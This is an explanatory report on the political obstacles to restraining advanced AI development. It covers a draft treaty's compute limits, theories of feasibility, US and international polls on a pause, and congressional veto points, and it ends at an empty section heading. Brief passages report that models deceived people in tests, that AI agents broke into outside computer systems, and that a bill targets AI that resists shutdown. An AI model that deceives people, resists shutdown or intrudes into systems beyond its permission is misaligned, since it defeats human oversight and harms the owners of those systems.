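# Political obstacles to restraining advanced AI development

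## What a restraint regime requires and what political feasibility means

Restraint of advanced artificial intelligence means binding national and international rules that slow, pause or prohibit the development of more capable AI systems. Such rules would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their supporters mostly want to prevent superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No government has banned superintelligence, though legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to do so in September 2026. A ban could fail because nobody can enforce it, or because governments never adopt it or soon abandon it. The second kind of failure is political and could happen even if every technical problem had a solution.

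### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. An automated process called training adjusts the weights over vast amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both use compute, the calculation done by specialised chips. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic.

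Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few can run the finished model. A rule on training therefore has to cover a modest number of very large buildings, whereas a rule on running models would have to cover almost everywhere. Models are also easy to copy (the weights of the largest openly published ones take up about a terabyte), and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. For these reasons, Barnett wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

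### The regime

The regime that Barnett analyses comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Barnett co-authored that draft and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. The draft is therefore a design by advocates, and a negotiated treaty would surely look different, but it is specific enough to show what governments would have to accept.

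At its centre is a training compute threshold, a limit on the calculation that anyone may use to train one model. The main limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues are these:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
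| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips in one cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities, within 120 days |

Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters would affect very few private individuals. The cluster limit also fits the limits on training. The authors calculate that sixteen H100s working at a realistic rate would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the lower training limit but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

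The upper threshold is lower than the amount of compute developers had already used to train models when Scher and colleagues proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses that would need further study.

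A compute threshold alone would not be effective for long, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the monitored band. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of sixty a year, which would bring the same model below the band in about fourteen months. The regime therefore also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains legal. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is easier than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around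 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

The regime's political prospects depend heavily on what it leaves alone. People could keep using existing AI models, companies could keep selling access to them, and large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring. But if inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The permission to keep using existing models also rests on a judgement that they are not catastrophically dangerous, and Barnett counts models as catastrophically dangerous if they can substantially help to develop more dangerous ones. Barnett's 2026 paper still makes that judgement. If governments waited until existing models were that dangerous, they would have to control inference too, which would burden ordinary users much more.

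### Five acts of consent

A restraint regime requires governments to pass domestic laws, reach agreements with rivals, admit inspectors, keep the rules for years and punish violations, and somebody can refuse each of these.

A treaty binds states, but companies own most of the chips, so in practice domestic law comes first. Each state would have to ban training above the limits, set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and penalise those who do forbidden work. In the United States this raises constitutional questions. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take private chips under the Fifth Amendment if it paid compensation. For the research limits, they point to American nuclear law, which treats certain information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The courts have never settled whether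 that rule violates free speech.

Agreement with rivals mainly means agreement between the United States and China. The draft gives them the initial seats on an executive council that acts only by consensus, and lets each veto the decisions of the technical body below the council. Both would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

The rules would also have to last. The draft has no expiry date, and its authors think a halt might last decades. A twenty-year rule would have to survive five American presidential elections and any changes in the economy and in relations with China. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Punishment for violations would start with sanctions and could escalate, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes.

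Doing four of these things does not make up for refusing the fifth. For example, a state that passes strict laws but keeps inspectors out gives its rivals no way to check whether it enforces those laws.

### Slowdown, pause and prohibition

Restraint comes in degrees. A slowdown lowers the pace of development, a pause stops it for a time, and a prohibition stops it until stated conditions are met. A slowdown is in one respect the easiest to adopt, because developers and their customers give up less.

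Barnett argues that slowing AI training requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it, because a government has to know who is training what in either case. A state that slows down alone also risks falling behind, so he concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. He makes an exception for governments that will accept much less certainty, since rules that rely on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety work, do not need comprehensive monitoring of chips. That exception is quite large, because a legislature looking for a modest first step would probably start with such rules.

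The length of the restraint makes a bigger difference. Barnett thinks that limits on research become necessary once restraint is to last more than a few months, so a short pause could omit this most intrusive part of the regime, and a single country could even adopt it alone. But such a pause would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the pause might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year stop might reduce the danger substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough.

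A prohibition also requires a decision about when to end it. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support for building it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Whether such conditions have been met is a matter of judgement, so under the draft's consensus rule, either Washington or Beijing could keep the ban in force by declining to agree that they had been. A government that foresees this has a reason not to sign.

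### The case against restraint on its merits

MIRI argues for a halt on the grounds that developers are not on course to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence, and that failing to do so could kill everyone. Many informed people reject this argument, or accept part of it and still oppose a halt.

Some think the danger is smaller. Scher and colleagues support their case with a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which only 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Opinion may have changed in the three years since, but the survey shows no consensus that extinction is likely.

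Others object that a halt would forgo scientific advances and useful automation, and that people who would have benefited from them lose out whether or not the danger was real. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities, surrender the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They answer the last point by arguing that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That may be right, but it depends on superintelligence being close and controllable by whoever builds it, and a critic need not accept either assumption.

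Opponents of a ban say that no precise line separates advanced AI from superintelligence, and that prohibition would push research underground. A compute threshold partly answers the first objection, because inspectors can count operations but cannot measure intelligence. However, the limit would be broad enough to forbid training new general-purpose models at a scale that developers have already used dozens of times without catastrophe. Others would rather build defences as dangers appear, or use AI systems to speed up alignment research, as teams at OpenAI and Anthropic have set out to do. Scher and colleagues reply that attack may outpace defence, at least for a time, and that too much is at stake to rely on early AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

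A legislator who votes against restraint for any of these reasons is judging its risks and benefits. Her vote is an obstacle for those who want a ban, but it doesn't show that the political process has failed.

### What political feasibility means

People commonly dismiss proposals as "politically infeasible," a phrase that often covers several different complaints. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) gave the term a more careful meaning. Roughly, a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They offer one test for whether something is feasible at all and another for whether it is more feasible than an alternative.

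The yes-or-no test concerns hard constraints. As Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, explains, these are facts such as logical contradictions and laws of nature, which no effort can overcome. The comparative test concerns soft constraints: economic circumstances, institutions, culture and the motivation of other people. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes it in full, and in symbols it comes to this. Outcome O₁ is more feasible for agent X than outcome O₂ is for agent Y when

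P(O₁ | X tries, soft constraints) > P(O₂ | Y tries, soft constraints).

Silva's example of a soft constraint is American health care. Other countries have cheaper and better arrangements, so reform is physically possible. Political culture and the interests of some voters, politicians and pressure groups block it, but persuasion or bargaining might shift all of these. The political obstacles to restraining AI are also soft constraints. On this account, calling restraint politically impossible can only mean that its chances are very low at present, and those chances can change.

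The phrase "if X tries" separates what is infeasible from what is merely unlikely. Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, although it could. But the Australian government could not eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried. Similarly, no government is now pressing for a global halt to AI development, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if one did.

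Southwood also distinguishes whether a proposal is feasible from how much would be lost by adopting it, so a ruinous proposal can still be feasible. Public opinion is one of several soft constraints, and a popular measure can fail in a little-known committee. An unpopular measure can be feasible if the people with the power to enact it are willing to bear the public's anger.

*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* raises a difficulty with this approach. If we assume that the agent tries, we leave out whatever keeps agents from trying. This is a serious problem for AI. If a president and a majority in Congress could pass a domestic ban tomorrow but didn't want to, a test that assumes their effort would rate the ban as quite feasible and miss the main obstacle to it.

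The remedy is to specify the agent carefully. Silva points out that a senator who wants to support a health bill need only vote for it, whereas campaigners have to win over the senator. Reluctance counts as a constraint on an agent only when it is someone else's. If the agents are those who favour restraint, an unwilling president therefore counts as an obstacle. Political feasibility, in this sense, is the likelihood that governments adopt a measure and keep it, given that its supporters make a serious attempt. An international agreement raises a further question because, as Southwood notes of groups in general, the members may be unable to act together even if each can do its part.

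### Barnett's five political risks

Barnett identifies five developments that could lower this likelihood. First, as the economy, the armed forces and private life come to rely on AI, the visible drawbacks of restraint grow, and voters may want development to continue. AI companies may gain enough money and influence to defeat restrictions. States may refuse international verification, especially at military sites. Leaders may be unwilling to make credible threats against violators. Finally, geopolitical change, such as the spread of AI development to more countries or a war between the United States and China, may remove the conditions for a deal.

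He treats these risks as connected. In his table of how they interact, four of the five aggravate the fifth, the refusal of verification, so political trouble elsewhere tends to make inspection harder. He also rates how hard each risk would be to reverse, but he gives no probabilities, and the list rests on reasoning about what could go wrong, with little measurement. It has no separate entry for legislative procedure, although the regime depends on domestic law, or for the competition that keeps companies developing more capable systems even when their leaders say they would prefer to slow down.

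## How much public support restraint has and how firm it is

Public opinion is the only soft constraint that already seems to favour restraint. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in some polls a clear majority supports pausing it. But a politician who relies on this support needs to know whether people would still hold this view after hearing the opposing arguments, and whether they care enough to vote on it.

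### Why support was 68 per cent in one poll and 48 per cent in another

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The following Wednesday Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among voters outside the two main parties, and 63 per cent among Republicans.

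A few days later, on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First polled more than two thousand adults in each of six countries for the news organisation Politico. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, paraphrases the two positions respondents could choose: that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because humanity stands to gain a great deal. In Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, between 45 and 51 per cent chose the pause, and between 31 and 40 per cent chose to continue. In the United States, 48 per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

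| | Data for Progress | Public First (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | More than 1,300 likely voters | 2,064 adults |
| Question | Support or oppose a described bill | Choose between two positions |
| For restraint | 68% | 48% |
| Against | 25% | 31% |
| Undecided | 7% | 22% |
| For restraint, among those who took a side | 73% | 61% |

Most of the 20-point gap in support between the polls comes from people without an opinion. Opposition was only 6 points higher in the Public First poll, but the undecided share was 15 points higher. If we leave out the undecided, the gap shrinks to 12 points.

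The choice of respondents explains little of this. Likely voters follow politics more closely than adults in general, so fewer of them should be undecided. Public First's figures support this: 16 per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 13 per cent of voters on the left did not know, so people who voted for neither side must have been undecided much more often. But counting only those two groups of voters, weighted equally because the 2024 election was close, raises support for a pause only from 48 to 51 per cent, and also raises support for continuing from 31 to 34 per cent.

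The news at the time doesn't explain the lower figure either. Public First polled people while AI researchers' warnings of extinction were in the headlines, just after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace. If this news had any effect, it should have raised support for a pause.

The remaining explanations are the question itself and probably the sponsor. The bill, as Common Dreams describes it, would forbid systems that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. Few people would say they want a machine they can't switch off. The bill also combines a ban with a pause, so someone who liked the ban but had doubts about the pause could still have said yes. Public First, by contrast, gave respondents a reason to say no by mentioning the benefits of more powerful models. People in surveys also tend to agree with whatever a question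 proposes, which raises support for a bill described to them but favors neither side when they choose between two positions.

A sponsor can influence a poll's result without dishonesty, because it chooses what to ask and which answers to publish. To measure the effect of wording properly, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to random parts of the same sample, since separate polls also differ in sample and date. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, examined whether answers change with the wording in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules at all. That finding suits the institute's agenda of oversight, but it is evidence against reading the 68 per cent as a mandate for prohibition.

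### How agreement shrinks as the question becomes more demanding

The share of Americans who believe AI is moving too fast has been stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of adults held this view in February, while only 2 per cent thought AI was moving too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher figure, 71 per cent, from a May poll by the polling company YouGov for *The Economist*. YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent at the turn of June. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 per cent from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, which interviewed a probability-based sample of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September.

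The share of people who think AI is moving too fast was about the same in September as in February, despite reports of AI agents hacking into outside computer systems and public statements by several researchers that AI might kill everyone. Differences between pollsters could hide a small change, but the share did not rise sharply.

Saying that AI is moving too fast also commits a person to very little, because the question doesn't mention what the government should do or what anyone would have to give up.

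Many more Americans worry that AI will cause human extinction than expect it to, so poll results depend heavily on how strongly the question is worded. On 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Public First poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 37 per cent saw at least a significant one, and 17 per cent thought it almost certain.

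Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of concern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Someone who mainly fears criminals and hostile governments may want tighter rules on who can use AI but see no need to limit how developers train it.

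Support for rules is very high. In September 2025, 80 per cent of adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The figure comes from the *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation. But Gallup did the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, so an advocate's choice of question can't explain the result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that in early 2026, 65 per cent of adults, including majorities in every party, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

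Public support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the conditions. The Future of Life Institute, which advocates restraint, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, and the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the method. According to Public Citizen, 64 per cent of respondents wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proven it safe. For expert-level AI, 40 per cent wanted a halt until it was provably safe and controllable, and 17 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible.

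More than twice as many people accepted a conditional halt as a permanent one. The draft treaty's halt is also conditional, but it might last decades, while someone who agrees to a pause "until proven safe" may well imagine a year or two of testing.

Most respondents in the CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, partly because they expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from it. Very few wanted to stop it completely. Attitudes in Europe seem similar. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary on a nine-country survey, describes a public that uses AI, sees its benefits and wants it regulated but not banned.

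Of the three degrees of restraint, a slowdown has the broadest support. A pause has plurality or majority support, depending on the question, and a permanent prohibition has majority support only when the question limits it to superintelligence. But a slowdown may not be much easier for governments to enforce than a halt, if Barnett is right that a lasting slowdown needs much the same monitoring.

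### Competition with China

Opponents of restraint most often argue that if America slows down, China will win. Polls give very different impressions of how well this argument persuades the public.

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But most respondents in the CBS News poll nine months later thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and has to develop it faster than China.

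These answers are compatible because a voter can want both care and a US lead. Fox didn't tell respondents that care would put China ahead, and fewer would probably have chosen caution if it had. Public First came closer to asking about this conflict, and nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax.

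The public as a whole seems to see competition as a real but secondary concern. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Americans' lack of confidence in their country's position may help opponents of restraint. Three times as many told the Pew Research Center that China had the more advanced AI as said the United States did, although many were unsure.

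A halt that also bound China would remove much of this conflict, so opinion about a unilateral pause is a poor guide to how people would judge a treaty. Some people who oppose a unilateral pause might support a joint one. Others might oppose the treaty too, because they distrust any agreement with Beijing.

### Opinion inside China

Public First did not include China in its six countries, and figures from Western democracies can't substitute for Chinese ones. Even a large and careful survey there would be hard to interpret. Pollsters work under state supervision, and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, so enthusiasm for AI could be either sincere or the safe answer. Online samples also tend to include too many educated people from cities.

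This bias wouldn't affect every result equally. A survey that found many Chinese people wanted a halt their government had not proposed would be more credible than one that found them content, since respondents would have gained nothing by saying they wanted a halt. But without competitive elections, public opinion affects policy less, and China's leaders could probably accept or refuse a treaty with less regard for the public than an American president would need.

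### The parties and Trump's voters

In YouGov's poll for *The Economist* around the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22.

In the meantime, Sanders, a left-wing senator, had proposed his ban, and Trump had argued against slowing down. We would expect this pattern if voters were starting to take their opinions from their leaders. But the comparison is between two pollsters with different methods, and in the CBS News poll, also from September, views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. We would need a few more surveys by the same pollster to tell. If opinion is sorting by party, a majority of the public could support restraint while nearly all of one party's legislators oppose it.

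In the Public First poll, 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. The margin of error was 2.2 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups, so this is close to an even split. Voters on the left favoured a pause by 58 per cent to 28.

Republican support also seems to depend more on what a poll asks. The share of Republicans who backed Sanders's bill was 19 points higher than the share of Trump voters who chose a pause, while the corresponding difference on the left was 14 points. The groups don't match exactly, since one poll sorted people by party and the other by their 2024 vote. Still, a Republican legislator could cite a poll to justify voting either way.

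Party loyalty on this issue is still weak. Labow reports that 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. According to the Los Angeles Times, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. That leaves room for a bipartisan bill, but it also means neither party would lose a valuable reputation by doing nothing.

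### Whether people vote on it

Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's votes, as distinct from what they think about it. On this measure restraint does badly.

*The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of respondents thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

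This implies that only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did. The calculation is crude because the figures are so heavily rounded, but it suggests that fear of extinction barely makes people more likely to treat AI as a voting issue.

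One explanation is that many people who are afraid think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he thought about machines killing everybody, as in the film *Terminator*, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Another is that some respondents don't mean "likely" very seriously, since people who truly expected AI to kill their children would presumably rank it above the price of petrol.

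The AP Voter Poll for the midterm elections on 3 November confirmed the order of priorities. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). The remaining voters were split among all other issues.

In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas opposed having one in their community.

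The contrast with *The Argument*'s 6 per cent comes partly from the form of the question. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, but they mention far fewer issues when they have to choose the top one or two. Data centres are also visible and local, unlike superintelligence. In earlier polling, CBS News traced the opposition to worries about the environment and resources, which a voter can hold without any view on how capable AI should become.

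Some candidates have tried to connect opposition to data centres with restraint of AI development. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, who won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August partly by appealing to fears about data centres, called for a pause on both building them and developing AI models. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres a central part of their campaigns.

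According to CBS News, the issue benefited Democrats because most opponents of data centres voted for them, but Democrats are more sceptical of AI to begin with, so many of these people would probably have voted Democratic anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican legislator may reasonably conclude that he can disagree with his voters about AI and keep his seat.

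Voters' priorities can shift quickly, though. The share of likely voters who named threats to democracy as their top issue rose from 18 to 28 per cent between June and July, while the share naming the economy fell from 38 to 27, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). AI was a low priority for voters in 2026, but that may not last, especially if an event affects people directly.

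### Would support collapse once people felt the costs?

The existing evidence suggests that public support is more likely to erode than collapse under a restraint regime. Sceptics can argue, with some justification, that this support is untested, because no respondent has lived under such a regime. Voters rank the economy as their top issue, so they could turn against a regime they blamed for falling share prices or a weaker economy.

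Gallup found that 80 per cent of respondents wanted rules even if they slowed AI development. This doesn't settle how firm the support is, because most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so slower development is hardly a sacrifice for them. A harder test would mention a lost medical treatment or a smaller pension. Public First came closest by setting a pause against large benefits for humanity, and the pause still led by 17 points in the United States.

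Attachment to AI also looked weak in early 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57 per cent thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite. In an April Fox News poll, 30 per cent of voters said AI hurt their own lives and 26 per cent said it helped, leaving over 40 per cent who reported neither. People with so little attachment to AI would not feel much immediate loss from restraint, particularly if they could keep the models they already use.

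Data centres offer a small example of people opposing AI despite a benefit they recognise. In a CBS News poll, more respondents thought a local data centre would be good for tax revenue than thought it would be bad, but large majorities still opposed one. This is only partly reassuring for supporters of restraint, because a data centre's nuisance is local and its revenue is spread widely, whereas a ban on training would prevent a danger that many people consider remote and might impose losses they could see.

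The polls also can't show how opinion would change in response to a well-funded campaign against restraint, or if people came to depend on AI much more than they do now. Support for safety rules would probably survive moderate costs. Support for a long halt is much less certain, because it weakens in polls as soon as respondents hear about AI's benefits.

### Would job losses increase it?

Many supporters of restraint expect people to lose work to AI and turn against it. There is some evidence for this. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, according to CBS News, and worry about jobs was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority.

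But these are correlations at a single moment. Concern about jobs may lead people to favour restrictions, or people who dislike AI may be quicker to believe that it will take jobs. More importantly, most Americans already expect job losses. YouGov (2026) reports that 63 per cent thought in February 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs, not significantly different from the previous September. That expectation has not made AI a leading issue, so any further effect would have to come from experiencing job losses. Actual losses might well make AI a leading issue, since they would tie it to the economy, which voters already care about most.

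Even so, anger about jobs might not help a restraint regime. The models that would replace workers in the next few years largely exist already, and the regime would let companies keep using them. Displaced workers might prefer taxes on automation, retraining or limits on what employers can do with AI. Theusch's main fear was that self-driving trucks would run day and night on Interstate 35 and take his job. The draft treaty would do very little to stop those trucks, because self-driving is a particular application.

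## Why majority support may not become law

A bill in the United States has to get through a congressional committee, the House of Representatives and the Senate. The president then has to sign it, or Congress has to override his veto. After that, an agency writes the detailed rules, and companies can challenge them in court. Each stage is a veto point, where one person or a minority can stop the measure, so supporters of restraint have to win at every one.

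### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that they would also need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its charter and have to hand over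 its technology for destruction.

The definition of superintelligence could make a ban harder to pass. In the sponsors' one-page summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than surpassing humans at nearly everything, and an opponent could argue that some models already on sale meet it. The press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds humans across most domains. Because violators could face prison, legislators would want to know which definition the law uses.

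The bill also bans what its sponsors call precursors of superintelligence, such as an AI system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Researchers have found that existing models have deceived people in tests, so the ban, read literally, might cover products in everyday use. Casar says nobody is going to take away ChatGPT.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the bill's sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and called for a more measured approach.

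### The veto points

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. From January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The numbers in this table are based on every member voting.

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | What they need |
|---|---|---|
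| Committee | The chair | Not to schedule it |
| House | The Speaker, or a majority of members | Control of the agenda, or all Republicans and 42 Democrats |
| Senate | A minority of senators | 41 of 100 |
| Signature | The president, with a minority in either chamber | A veto, and 146 representatives or 34 senators to uphold it |
| Agency rules | The president's appointees | Delay, or lenient rules |
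| Courts | A company the rules affect | A judge willing to suspend them, and higher courts that agree |

Most bills die in committee, usually without a vote. In March, Sanders introduced a separate bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no further action as of June. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but members of the governing party rarely defy their leaders this way.

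Democrats will chair the committees from January, which removes one obstacle but may create another. A new cabinet department with criminal penalties and a foreign policy would fall under several committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming chairs are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, talks of responsible regulation that also fosters innovation, so she seems unlikely to move quickly on a ban.

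Hakeem Jeffries, the likely House Speaker, could lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes. That margin only matters if he holds a vote, and many Democrats from competitive seats would rather not choose between their voters and a major industry on a bill that has no chance of becoming law.

The Senate is harder because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate. With 56 seats, Democrats need at least four Republican votes (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026), plus one more for every Democrat who votes no. They could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but that would gain them little on a bill the president would veto anyway.

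Leicht, an AI policy writer who opposes a pause, doubts that its supporters could ever reach 60 votes in the Senate. In *Press Play To Continue*, written soon after the data-centre bill, he says that a pause appeals to the populist left and the populist right, a combination that tends to frighten the moderates who decide what passes. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, but Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it outright.

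Leicht's argument is a good one about the Congress he was describing, but part of it is out of date. He thought the pause movement had no moderate counterpart that could benefit from its pressure. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits. Neither bill would pause development, but they suggest that moderates will take up the danger itself, when Leicht had expected them to focus on jobs instead.

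### The president

President Trump's opposition is the largest obstacle in Washington. He has withdrawn AI policies he inherited from President Biden and presents AI as a winner-take-all race between countries. At the United Nations in September, he denounced what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and three days after the midterms he offered to work with states that want to get rich by embracing AI.

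Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Those Republicans would have to defy their own president on a subject he has made a test of national strength. Unless he changes his mind, a law restraining AI development probably has to wait until his term ends in January 2029.

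Trump might change his position. Before the election he said he would veto everything from a Democratic Congress, but by 20 November he was talking about working with Democrats on healthcare. Sanders told NPR that the president "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). This gives supporters of restraint some hope, but Trump could easily be persuaded to change back, and restraints on AI development need to last.

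### After the signature

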